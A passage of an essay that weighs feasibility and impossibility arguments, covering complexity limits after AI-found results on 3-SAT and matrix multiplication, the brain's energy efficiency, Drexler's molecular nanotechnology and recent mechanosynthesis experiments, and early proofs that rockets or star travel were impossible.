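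P versus NP remains open. Gasarch had one more reason for believing P≠NP than for believing the other conjectures, which was that a fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP. According to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), tens of thousands of problems are known to be equivalent in this sense. Researchers in many fields have looked for a fast method for any of them, and all have failed. This is better evidence than there was for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but it is the same kind, and October's results weakened it. A long record of human failure may show only that the problem was too hard for people.

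Attempts to prove such limits can go wrong by assuming what they need to prove. In *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, Allender and Williams (2025) pointed out that a published proof that SAT needs something close to exhaustive search relied on an unjustified assumption about how every possible algorithm must work. Bremermann's point about searching is sound, but it doesn't establish a limit on solving without a similar assumption.

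### Faster in theory

The refutation has not made any real 3-SAT problem easier. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider uses OpenAI's settings to calculate how large a problem must be before the new algorithm does anything except try every possibility. The version with the best running time needs at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store a problem that large.

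The formula partly explains this. With constants ignored and logarithms taken to base 2, log log n/√log n is about 0.97 for a million variables, so the exponent is barely smaller than n. It falls to two thirds of n only at 2¹⁰⁰ variables. The improvement for finding three numbers that sum to zero is also small. On a list of a million numbers, replacing n² with n^1.9992 would save about 1% of the time, even if each step took no longer than before.

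Later versions may do better. Mathematicians published simpler proofs of the 3-SAT result within days, and theoretical breakthroughs have sometimes led to useful methods. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan showed that linear programming, a basic method of planning and scheduling, has a polynomial-time algorithm. His algorithm was too slow to use, but Narendra Karmarkar found a practical one five years later. But nobody uses the matrix multiplication methods that held the theoretical record for decades. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI had released earlier in October 2026. He expected some of their ideas to become useful once people understood them.

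A theoretical limit can also hold without mattering in practice. Engineers have long checked chip designs by using SAT programs to solve formulas with millions of variables. The programs exploit the structure of these formulas, whereas the Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns the hardest formula of each size.

### Limits with proofs

Undecidability is different because Alan Turing proved it. If a program H could always determine whether a given program halts, it would be possible to write a second program, D, that reads a program's text and uses H to check whether that program halts when run on its own text. If H's answer is "halts", D runs forever, and otherwise D stops. When D runs on its own text, H's answer about D is therefore wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

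This argument assumes nothing about how H works, how fast it is or how clever its designer was, so a better algorithm cannot overturn it the way one overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

Undecidability also affects quite small programs. The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the greatest number of steps that any program with n states can take before halting on a Turing machine, the simple computer that Turing used in his proof. BB(5) is 47,176,870. In 2016, Adam Yedidia and Aaronson showed that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot determine BB(8000), and by October 2026 others had shown the same for BB(230).

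The usual proof builds a small program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms and halts if it finds one. Kurt Gödel showed that the axioms, if consistent, cannot prove that this program will never halt. But if they determined the Busy Beaver number for programs of that size, they would be enough to prove it, because a proof could trace the program for that many steps and show that it had not halted.

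These limits do not prevent a machine from being far more capable than people. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher sceptical of runaway progress, pointed out that no increase in performance makes an undecidable problem decidable. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, agreed but answered that a superintelligence would not need to solve such problems. People cannot solve them in general either. Yampolskiy's suggestion that quantum computers avoid most of the limits from computational complexity is less convincing. For a search with no structure to exploit, a quantum computer needs about the square root of the usual number of steps, and researchers proved in the 1990s that no quantum method can do better. This speedup would raise Bremermann's 309 choices to about 618.

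Proofs about speed are rarer and usually cover only certain kinds of program. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) describes a proof that OpenAI's AI found in November. It shows that any method that multiplies two n × n matrices using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. For matrices of 1,000 rows, that is about three million, compared with a billion for the method taught in schools. A method discovered in October has the same exponent, so in theory the limit's exponent is the best possible. The proof does not cover programs that manipulate individual bits.

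In the same week, AI also proved an algebraic counterpart of P≠NP, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains. The result concerns the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs. No program that uses only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a polynomial number of steps. Ordinary programs can also use other operations, so P versus NP is still unsettled.

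Markov classed Bremermann's limit, NP and undecidability together as fundamental limits, although the first rests on a physical estimate, the second on the unproved conjecture that P ≠ NP, and the third on a theorem.

### Is the brain near the limit?

Some writers on AI have used the human brain as a benchmark for what hardware can achieve. The brain runs on about 20 watts and has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. If each synapse passes on about one signal a second, each signal uses about 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is about 70 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit, which seems to leave enormous room for improvement.

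In a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell argued that this comparison is misleading and that the brain is close to the practical limits of energy efficiency. The Landauer limit applies to slow, unreliable erasure, and a fast, reliable switch needs tens of times as much energy. A synapse also does more than flip a bit, because it scales a signal by the strength of the connection. This takes many charged particles, since random thermal motion would swamp the result if there were only a few. The brain must then send the signals along its wiring, which Cannell thought accounted for much of the energy it uses.

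He concluded that if the brain were a million times less efficient than physics allows, hardware could improve about a millionfold after it matched the brain. AI systems might make that improvement themselves, and quickly. If the brain is already near the limit, matching it would use up most of the available gains, and a sudden jump in capability from better hardware would be less likely.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, and other readers objected to Cannell's treatment of wires. Cannell had modelled a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long and assumed that moving a bit across each tile takes about 10⁻¹⁹ joules. That makes 10⁻¹³ joules per millimetre, close to the figure for real wires on chips. The critics thought this match was a coincidence. Charging a wire takes about ½CV². With a typical capacitance of 0.2 picofarads per millimetre, this comes to 10⁻¹³ joules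 at 1 volt, but only a hundredth as much at 0.1 volts. Optical fibre is further from the model, since about 10⁻¹³ joules of light can carry a bit for tens of kilometres. Optical parts are too bulky to replace all the brain's connections, but the limit still depends on the voltage and the choice of wire, so it is a device-level limit rather than a consequence of Landauer's principle.

The brain's efficiency is also hard to estimate because we don't know how much computing it does. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, judged that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software. One of his methods gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second on 700 watts. By that measure, the brain is 35 times as efficient as the H100 at Carlsmith's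 central figure, 3,500 times as efficient at the top of the range, and about a third as efficient at the bottom.

Cannell could still be roughly right about the energy that any brain-like machine needs. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so natural selection would have favoured efficient brains. But the efficiency that evolution reached is not a limit for engineers who use other materials.

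Cannell's conclusion would also limit AI less than it might appear to. A data centre that draws a gigawatt could run 50 million machines as efficient as the brain, or 500,000 at a hundredth of its efficiency. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a machine that used 1,000 times the brain's power would cost two dollars an hour in electricity. A machine could run faster than a brain despite a limit on energy per operation, as long as its owner can supply the power and remove the heat. Better software could reduce the number of operations a task needs, and Cannell's calculations about wires and synapses set no limit on that.

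## Was the case for molecular nanotechnology sound?

Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed use of tiny machines to build objects by bringing reactive molecules together at chosen points. Eric Drexler described it for general readers in *Engines of Creation* in 1986 and published his calculations in *Nanosystems* in 1992. His case for it is the best-known feasibility argument about mature technology. Chemists and physicists argued over it for decades with few relevant experiments. In 2025 and 2026, a Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, carried out some of the basic chemical steps.

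### Exploratory engineering

*Nanosystems* is a work of exploratory engineering, so it relies on well-tested physics and wide safety margins and makes no claim about dates. Drexler wrote that the method explores "the timeless implications of known physical law" (quoted in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*). According to Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he cited as a precedent the early engineers who worked out that rockets could reach orbit before anyone could build them.

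Drexler's method influenced his choice of materials. Someone who wanted a working molecular machine soon would probably start with proteins, because cells already make them, but proteins are hard to model. Drexler mostly chose diamond and similar solids, in which strong bonds hold every atom in place. Nanowerk's *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* explains that small errors in the assumed forces between atoms hardly affect the predicted behaviour of such stiff structures. This choice gave him more confidence in his calculations, but nobody knew how to shape these materials into molecular machine parts.

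### The machines in *Nanosystems*

In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random, and chemists control the product by choosing molecules that will react only in the right places. Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, in which a machine carries a reactive molecule to one site and presses it into place, keeping it away from the many other sites where it might react.

Freitas and Merkle (2004), two long-time proponents of molecular nanotechnology, summarise Drexler's designs in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. The simplest complete system has about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, would fit in a cube 100 nanometres across, and could work with one error in 10⁸ operations. A more advanced design has an arm 100 nanometres long, with about four million atoms, for which Drexler calculated an error rate of one in 10¹⁵.

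Heat makes the tip of such an arm vibrate, so the arm must be stiff enough to keep its molecule near the target. If the tip has stiffness s, the chance that it is more than a distance d to the side of its average position is

exp(−sd²/2kT).

At room temperature, a tip with a stiffness of 25 newtons per metre would be more than 0.1 nanometres off target about once in 10¹³ tries. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, this would happen about once in 180,000 tries. The physics behind the formula is secure, but a modest error in estimating the arm's stiffness would change the predicted error rate by many orders of magnitude.

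A single arm would be too slow to build anything large. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* calculates that a device adding a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to make one gram. *Nanosystems* proposes to make a kilogram in less than 10⁴ seconds (2.8 hours). If the product were carbon, that would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ such devices. They would make tiny blocks, larger machines would join these into bigger blocks, and still larger machines would join those. Drexler estimated, in a remark quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, that if each stage joined a thousand pieces, building a car from molecules would take only ten stages.

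Open Philanthropy reprints the book's list of expected capabilities. The list includes a production system that could make a kilogram of product in 10⁴ seconds and could also double its own capital stock in that time. It also includes mechanical logic gates that release less than 10⁻²¹ joules each time they switch. That is about a third of the Landauer limit at room temperature, so only reversible gates could release so little.

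### What the ribosome shows

Ribosomes are one good piece of evidence for Drexler. These structures in cells make proteins by reading instructions from a strand of RNA and joining amino acids in the specified order. Carrier molecules deliver the amino acids ready to react. Nanowerk argues that ribosomes therefore demonstrate each of the basic operations a molecular factory would need.

But a ribosome works in warm water and relies on random motion to bring its parts. It makes a chain, which usually has to fold into a useful shape afterwards. In bacteria it adds about 20 amino acids a second and gets about one in every few thousand wrong. Drexler's arm would work at least 50,000 times as fast with an error rate at least a hundred billion times lower, and no organism comes near either figure.

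Richard Jones draws a different lesson from biology in Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter*. Cells use self-assembly and molecules that change shape, methods that suit watery surroundings, where random motion dominates and momentum hardly matters. Drexler's machines would instead use stiff parts in a vacuum. Engineers who copied the cell's methods can design DNA structures to order, and they delivered the messenger RNA in covid vaccines inside self-assembled particles.

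### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Drexler's most famous critic was Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule. In 2001 he said that "self-replicating, mechanical nanobots are simply not possible in our world" (quoted in Freitas and Merkle).

Smalley argued that a machine would need a separate finger to control each of the several neighbouring atoms involved in a chemical reaction. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit, since they would themselves be made of atoms, and too sticky, since an atom that had bonded to a finger might not detach at the right moment.

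Drexler replied that he had not proposed such fingers. *Mechanosynthesis*, a 2026 commentary from a cryonics publication, explains that his tools would hold a whole reactive group by an ordinary chemical bond. The shapes of the tool and the target would guide the other atoms, much as in an enzyme. Whether the tool released the group would depend on which bond broke first, and a designer could choose the tool accordingly.

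In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley granted that enzymes and ribosomes can do precise chemistry, but said they need water and can make only what is stable in it. He argued that without enzymes or ribosomes, simple mechanical motion along a few directions could not make two molecules react exactly as intended.

This was a limit on every possible tool, but Smalley had derived it from only one picture of how a tool might work. In the same year, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Osaka used the tip of an atomic force microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put atoms back, by mechanical contact alone. That did not show that a factory could be built, but it was hard to reconcile with the claim that mechanical chemistry is impossible in general. Smalley himself had said in 2000 that when scientists call something impossible, "they're probably wrong".

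### Heat, surfaces and the missing path

Jones had better objections, though he found no obvious errors in *Nanosystems*. In *Soft Machines* (2004), he questioned whether scaled-down mechanical engineering would work, because heat keeps nanometre-sized parts in constant random motion and the forces between their surfaces are very strong for their size. Jones thought that supporters seriously underestimated these problems, particularly for machines meant to run in ordinary conditions rather than in a vacuum at very low temperatures.

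Drexler's book includes calculations of vibration, surface attraction and drag between sliding parts. Jones called his estimates plausible given the tools of the time, but said that later science had revised parts of the account. Many vital components also remained "black boxes", with a stated function but no worked-out design.

Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, replied to Soft Machines that for many uses the choice of chemistry mattered less than the ability to do systematic engineering. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, disagreed because every proposed material would have its own surface problems. For instance, when a solid loses atoms from its surface, the remaining ones may rearrange. He thought Drexler was right to concentrate on hydrogen-coated diamond, one of the few surfaces that keep a regular structure. But he said nobody had yet demonstrated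 even one of the chemical steps in *Nanosystems*.

Supporters also disagreed about how to develop the technology. Drexler worked backwards from diamond factories to simpler machines that would operate in liquid, and from those to building blocks that would assemble themselves. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle wanted to start by placing carbon on diamond directly. Jones could not see how anyone would get from soft machines to hard ones, and thought the direct route would be very difficult. But Phoenix's group called it plausible that someone would build a molecular fabricator within a decade. Jones called this highly implausible, and 22 years later no one has built one.

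The Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle founded, responded by adding Jones's and Moriarty's concerns to a list of technical challenges that it called "lengthy but almost certainly incomplete".

Some supporters blame a hostile scientific establishment for the slow progress. Jones replies in Soft Machines that the quarrel was mostly American and that researchers elsewhere, including in China, were free to ignore it. He thinks supporters underestimated the practical difficulties and may have drawn the wrong lessons from biology.

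### The 2006 review

The US Congress asked for an assessment of whether molecular self-assembly could be used in manufacturing. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), written in response, also considered Drexler's more ambitious factories. To make large objects cheaply, these factories would need very few errors, very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency. The committee concluded that theorists could calculate these properties, but that they "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

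Open Philanthropy notes that the committee did not identify a specific mistake in Drexler's calculations. The committee found them hard to judge because many of the key ideas were untested. It also observed that a model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments linked to the theory.

Each side could find support in this. Drexler, in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, calls the recommendations favourable. Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible, but it had consulted very few sources on the subject. The American committee's caution was better founded because, as the stiff arm example shows, an error rate can be correctly derived from a formula and still be unreliable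 if nobody has measured the inputs.

### How suddenly would it arrive?

In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson argued in Overcoming Bias that Drexler was right about the physics, and that little in *Nanosystems* was likely to be very wrong, but that he was wrong about the technology's social consequences. Drexler's later book *Radical Abundance* suggested that the technology could transform the world as quickly as the internet did. The only argument Hanson could find for this was that a mature factory would work quickly.

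A one-kilogram factory that doubled every 10⁴ seconds would grow to a million tonnes in three and a half days, if its owners could supply the materials and energy and remove the heat. Some AI takeover scenarios depend on such growth. But it starts only after someone has built the first factory, and we can't infer from the doubling time how long that will take. Hanson compared ignoring that time to concluding, from the speed of jet aircraft, that the first industrial nation could have conquered the world.

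He guessed that people had come 10% to 30% of the way since 1986, which would leave one to three centuries at the same pace, but the pace could change. A reader replied that capable machine intelligence would make it reasonable to expect faster progress. Jones is less sure, because AI may not help much if the proposal has a more fundamental problem than a lack of effort.

Hanson also disputed Drexler's expectation that abundance would leave people with little to fight over. People who grow richer usually keep wanting more, and those with less energy, fewer raw materials or worse designs would still be poor by comparison. Even accurate physical calculations could not settle that question.

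### Placing carbon on silicon

According to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, CBN Nano Technologies grew out of Nanofactory Corporation, which the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote its papers with many others, so the experiments partly continue their own theoretical work.

The CBN team used a modified scanning tunnelling microscope. An ordinary one moves a sharp metal tip just above a surface and maps it by measuring a tiny current across the gap. The exact arrangement of atoms at the end of the tip is often uncertain and can change during an experiment, so the tip is a poor chemical tool. The team instead scattered tall, identical molecules over one silicon surface and moved a flat silicon chip above them. Each upright molecule serves as a tip for imaging the chip and carries the material for one reaction.

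In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used this method at 4 K to build with pairs of carbon atoms. Their tool was a small, three-legged molecular cage. A germanium atom at its top held the carbon pair, and an iodine atom covered the reactive end.

To place a pair, they first removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip's coating, which left two silicon atoms ready to bond. They removed the iodine with a voltage, aligned the tool with the site and then reduced the voltage to zero. They repeatedly brought the surfaces together and pulled them apart, moving 50 picometres (0.05 nanometres) closer each time and checking the image after each attempt, until the carbon bonded to one of the silicon atoms. As the surfaces separated, the bond to the germanium broke, and the carbon pair tipped over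 and bonded to the other silicon atom.

The team could then add a pair beside the first, or attach one to it to make a chain of four carbon atoms. They measured the success rate of each step separately:

| Step | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place one pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
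| Extend the neighbouring pair | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Multiplying these rates gives about a 70% chance of finishing the eight-atom structure without an error. The last step is probably hardest because the new carbon can react with the finished chain next to its target. Cowie and colleagues' largest pattern was an X made of nine separate pairs, or 18 atoms.

The result also shows that simple predictions can be wrong. The carbon nearly always moved from the tool to the silicon, even though, by one calculation, its bond with germanium was slightly stronger than its bond with silicon (5.20 electronvolts against 5.14). A designer who compared only those two numbers might have expected the carbon to stay on the tool. A fuller simulation did reproduce the transfer.

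The same tool was much less predictable on bare silicon, without the hydrogen coating. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found that the tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts (54%). In many of the others, it pulled out a silicon atom. This unpredictability limited them to about five planned steps in a row.

They then designed a second tool for removing silicon. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more firmly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 trials at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K. They used it to remove about ten atoms in an L-shaped pattern. In one case a stray silicon atom remained on the surface, and they removed it with another tool molecule, a simple form of error correction.

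100 successes in 100 trials are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. A repeat by another laboratory would be useful, since CBN has applied for patents on the work and keeps the data private.

### From dozens of steps to billions

The National Research Council had explained that errors matter more as products become more complex, because each added part is another chance of failure, and at some point hardly any finished products work. At a 93% success rate per step, a sequence of 100 steps without correction would succeed about 0.07% of the time. For an even chance of completing a billion steps, the error rate per step would have to be below about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred million times lower than the 7% in the first example.

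Correcting errors makes the task easier. If researchers could find and repair 99% of their failures, the same 100 steps would succeed about 93% of the time. But for a billion steps, they could miss no more than about one failure in 100 million. A factory could also discard bad parts before joining them, though a large product would still have to tolerate some errors. Even at Drexler's rate of one error in 10¹⁵, a kilogram of carbon assembled atom by atom would contain about 50 billion mistakes.

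| | Bacterial ribosome | *Nanosystems* | CBN experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Warm water | Vacuum, room temperature | Vacuum, 4 K or 77 K |
| Steps per second per device | About 20 | More than a million | Far fewer than one |
| Errors per step | About one in a few thousand | One in 10¹⁵ for the advanced arm | 3% to 16% when placing carbon on prepared sites |
| Product | Protein chain | Objects of a kilogram or more | Patterns of up to 18 carbon atoms |

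Speed may be as large a problem as accuracy. CBN's method requires an image after each approach, and every transfer uses up a tool molecule, so the team has to move to a fresh one. A factory would need an enormous number of tools working at once, and it would have to reload them automatically.

### Which disputes are over

The experiments refute Smalley's objections in their general form. A single molecule moving straight towards a surface could cause an intended reaction and release its material, without a finger for every atom. The researchers could make a tool hold on or let go by changing its structure. *Mechanosynthesis* is right that fat and sticky fingers have become design problems in these systems. Moriarty's complaint that nobody had demonstrated a basic step is out of date, although CBN built on silicon and has not yet made diamond.

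Moriarty's broader point about surfaces still matters. When Blue and colleagues removed silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the atoms around the gaps sometimes moved and formed new bonds by themselves, in one case while the microscope was scanning. A factory's designers would have to predict such changes for every intermediate stage of a product.

Jones's objections about heat and surface forces remain largely untested, because CBN ran its experiments in a cold vacuum, where he expected these problems to be least serious. The experiments also involved no molecular bearings, gears or motors. They give some support to Freitas and Merkle's direct route, since the team made its tools by ordinary chemistry and did not need Drexler's intermediate machines. But nobody has shown how to get from those tools to a factory.

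Drexler was therefore right, decades before these experiments, that machines could control chemical reactions by position. The speeds, error rates and outputs in *Nanosystems* are still only calculations. Testing even the error rate would require a stiff molecular arm that works at room temperature, which nobody can yet build.

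## Were the proofs that space travel is impossible wrong?

Engineers have built Moon rockets but not Drexler's factory, so for space travel we can compare both the feasibility designs and the proofs of impossibility with what happened. In the 1920s and 1940s, critics argued that a rocket could not leave the Earth, or would have to be absurdly large to reach the Moon. In the 1960s, two scientists argued that nobody would ever travel to another star. Most of the arithmetic in these arguments was correct, and the mistakes were in what the critics chose to calculate.

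### Bickerton's explosive

In 1926 Alexander Bickerton, a chemist who had taught in New Zealand, argued that shooting anything at the Moon was impossible. Arthur C. Clarke reprinted the passage in *Profiles of the Future*, which *Quotes* (Arsov, 2025) excerpts at length. A projectile needs a speed of about 7 miles (11 kilometres) a second to escape the Earth, and a gram moving that fast has 15,180 calories of energy. Nitroglycerine, which Bickerton called the most violent explosive, releases fewer than 1,500 calories per gram, so it has only a tenth of the energy it needs to escape, even with no payload. Kickshaws was still repeating the argument in 1935 in *Random Notes*, a New Zealand newspaper column, with dynamite in place of nitroglycerine.

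The figures are right, and a lump of nitroglycerine cannot lift its own entire mass out of the Earth's gravity. But a rocket burns most of its propellant near the Earth and leaves it behind, so many grams of propellant can supply the energy for one gram of payload. Bickerton's limit was valid, but it applied to a machine that nobody was proposing. Clarke pointed this out, and added that kerosene burned with liquid oxygen releases more energy per gram than nitroglycerine.

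### The rocket equation

A rocket speeds up by throwing mass backwards. If it expels a small mass dm at speed vₑ, conservation of momentum requires the remaining mass m to gain a speed dv, where m dv = vₑ dm. Adding up these gains as the rocket gets lighter gives

m₀/m₁ = exp(Δv/vₑ),

where m₀ is the mass at the start, m₁ the mass when the propellant has gone, and Δv the total change in speed. The quantity m₀/m₁ is called the mass ratio.

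Reaching low orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, including what the rocket loses to gravity and air resistance on the way up. Hydrogen burned with oxygen leaves a good engine at about 4.5 kilometres a second. The mass ratio, which is the rocket's mass at launch divided by its mass after burning its propellant, is therefore exp(9.4/4.5), or about 8, so seven eighths of the rocket at launch is propellant. Even Bickerton's nitroglycerine could in principle launch a rocket out of Earth's gravity. If an engine could turn all of the nitroglycerine's energy into motion, the exhaust would leave at 3.5 kilometres a second, and the mass ratio for escape would be about 24.

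A slow exhaust makes the mass ratio enormous. The American physicist Goddard (1919) measured ordinary powder rockets and found that they turned only 2% of their energy into motion, with an exhaust speed of about 1,000 feet a second. At that speed, escape from the Earth would require a mass ratio of about 10¹⁶. A critic who tested the rockets on sale could have correctly concluded that they would never escape the Earth, but would have been wrong to conclude the same of all rockets. Goddard used a better nozzle to raise the exhaust speed to nearly 8,000 feet a second, which reduces the required ratio to about 100.

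According to Froman's *The Earth as a Man-Controlled Space Ship* (1962), a single-stage rocket would need a mass ratio of 65 with kerosene or 17 with hydrogen to escape the Earth. If tanks and engines weigh a tenth as much as the propellant, the ratio cannot exceed 11, even with no payload. Engineers get around this limit by dropping empty stages, because the ratios of successive stages multiply. Three stages with a ratio of 4 each give 64. With the same tank and engine weights, such a rocket would weigh almost 190 tonnes at launch for each tonne of payload.

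### Campbell's million tons

In 1941 the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell did treat the vehicle as a rocket. He calculated that it would have to weigh a million tons at launch for every pound of payload it carried to the Moon and back, a ratio of about two billion to one. Clarke found nothing wrong with the mathematics but thought the assumptions were hopeless. Campbell had chosen a route that wasted energy and an acceleration so gentle that the rocket would burn most of its fuel holding itself up against gravity.

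With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres a second, a mass ratio of two billion corresponds to a total speed change of about 64 kilometres a second. The Apollo missions needed about 18. The mass ratio grows exponentially with the speed change, so overstating the speed change by a factor of three or four can overstate the mass by a factor of millions. The Saturn V weighed about 3,000 tonnes and the capsule that returned weighed about 5.5 tonnes, a ratio of a little over 500.

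Other estimates came much closer. Time's *Interplanetary Travel* reported a calculation, made soon after the war, that a 100-ton ship would need nearly 8,000 tons of propellant to leave the Earth. Dyson's *Interstellar Transport* (1968) put the ratio for landing on the Moon and returning at 1,024, about twice the Saturn V's, partly because Dyson assumed a slower exhaust than that of the Saturn V's hydrogen-burning upper stages.

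### What the rocket pioneers got right

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the rocket equation in 1903. He had also considered other ways to reach space. A paper reprinted in *Prelude to the Space Age* includes his calculation that a balloon of 100,000 cubic metres could carry a kilogram of instruments to only 27 kilometres. A Japanese balloon made of very thin plastic reached twice that height in 2013, but Tsiolkovsky was right that no balloon could leave the atmosphere.

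Tsiolkovsky proposed burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, and later proposed rockets with several stages. Both ideas are now standard. He overestimated the exhaust speed at 5.7 kilometres a second, which would make the mass ratio for orbit about 5 instead of 8. *Works on Rocket Technology* (Tsiolkovsky, 1947) includes the edition of his work published in the year of Bickerton's attack, with its chapters on the available energy and the efficiency of rockets.

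Critics also objected that air friction would keep a rocket red-hot for most of the first hundred miles. In a 1921 answer printed in Scientific American, Goddard wrote that this would happen only if the rocket flew fast the whole way through air as dense as at sea level. His rocket would stay below 2,000 feet a second for the first 20 miles, and at that height the air pressure would be 1% of its value at the ground.

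Hermann Oberth's 1923 book recommended liquid fuels, including alcohol. The V-2, the German missile of 1944, burned alcohol with liquid oxygen. According to Airplanes and Rockets, it produced 27 tons of thrust for 71 seconds, whereas Goddard's first liquid-fuel motor had produced a few pounds 21 years earlier.

British enthusiasts designed whole Moon ships. *Rocket Ship Plans*, a newspaper report, describes a 1933 plan for a 5,000-ton ship with a 20-ton cabin. It would burn 4,000, then 400, then 60 tons of hydrogen and oxygen. With an exhaust speed of 4.5 kilometres a second, the three burns could add a total of about 21 kilometres a second to the ship's speed if the upper stages' tanks weighed almost nothing. That is more than Apollo needed, though the weight of real tanks would have used up much of the margin.

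Air & Space Magazine's *H.M.S. Moon Rocket* describes a lunar ship that the British Interplanetary Society designed in the late 1930s. It was to weigh about 1,000 tons and drop more than 2,000 small solid-fuel rockets as they burned out. Like that ship, Apollo carried three people, dropped spent parts of its rocket, landed on legs and came home by parachute. But Apollo's main engines burned liquid fuel, its rocket weighed three times as much, and the craft that returned to Earth stayed in lunar orbit instead of landing on the Moon.

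The designers' worst estimate was of the cost. The 1933 plan was to cost £20 million, and Apollo cost roughly a hundred times as much after inflation. Clarke, who belonged to the society, admitted that he and other enthusiasts had underestimated the cost and overestimated the time. He wrote that "we would have been completely discouraged" if they had known in the 1930s that space travel would take billions of dollars.

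Advocates of spaceflight foresaw the general course of development. In *Rocket Propulsion* (1947), Gatland expected spaceflight to grow in stages out of the V-2 and described a proposal to send a person up 200 miles in a rocket based on it. In 1961 the United States sent Alan Shepard up 116 miles on a descendant of the V-2. Other correct predictions were partly luck. During the war Clarke said that a Moon rocket would be as tall as St Paul's Cathedral, and Centauri Dreams' *Clarke* (2013) notes that the Saturn V matched the cathedral's height to within a few feet.

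Drexler says in Futurismic that the pioneers succeeded because they understood rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures. This explains their success with the parts that follow from the rocket equation, such as fast exhaust and staging, but that knowledge didn't help them with costs.

### Purcell's trip to a star

In the lecture *Radioastronomy and Communication Through Space* (1960), the Nobel prizewinning physicist Edward Purcell set aside travel within the solar system and considered a round trip to a place 12 light years away. The ship would reach 99% of the speed of light each way and return after 28 years. The crew would age only ten years, because time passes more slowly for fast travellers.

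Near the speed of light c, the rocket equation becomes

m₀/m₁ = [(c + v)/(c − v)]^(c/2vₑ),

where v is the speed the ship reaches from rest. A perfect fusion rocket has an exhaust speed of about c/8, so merely getting up to speed would take a mass ratio of 1.6 billion. Purcell therefore allowed himself the best propellant possible, equal amounts of matter and antimatter that turn entirely into light. The exhaust speed is then c, and the ratio is the square root of 1.99/0.01, or about 14.

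The ship has to change its speed by that much four times, to leave home, stop at the star, leave the star and stop at home. Its starting mass must therefore be 14⁴, or about 40,000, times its final mass. A ten-ton payload would need a 400,000-ton ship, half of it antimatter. To accelerate at one g, the ship would at first have to emit 10¹⁸ watts of gamma rays. Purcell called this a little more than the sunlight that reaches the Earth, but it is about six times as much. Hydrogen atoms in space would also hit the ship with as much energy as protons from a large particle accelerator. Purcell called the idea preposterous and said that talk of travelling around the universe belonged "on the cereal box".

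Phoenix (2015), in *The Cereal Box*, accepts the calculation but objects that Purcell chose the speed, the return journey and the rule that the ship carry all its own propellant. The first two choices account for nearly all of the 40,000:

| Trip to a star 12 light years away | Years each way | Mass ratio, perfect photon rocket | Mass ratio, perfect fusion rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of light speed, there and back, with stops | 14 | 40,000 | 6 × 10³⁶ |
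| 99% of light speed, one way, with a stop | 14 | 200 | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 50% of light speed, one way, with a stop | about 25 | 3 | 6,600 |
| 10% of light speed, one way, with a stop | about 120 | 1.2 | 5 |

A low mass ratio doesn't make a ship practical. At half the speed of light, ten tons of payload still need ten tons of antimatter, and physicists have made less than a millionth of a gram in total. Accelerating at one g, the ship would initially use more than four times as much power as humanity does. But these are problems of manufacturing and cost, which Purcell had explicitly put aside to argue from mechanics alone.

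He also made the sounder point in his lecture that large antennas could send a ten-word message across the same 12 light years for about a dollar's worth of electricity. Radio is therefore the better choice for anyone who only wants to exchange information, even if travel is possible.

### Von Hoerner's power problem

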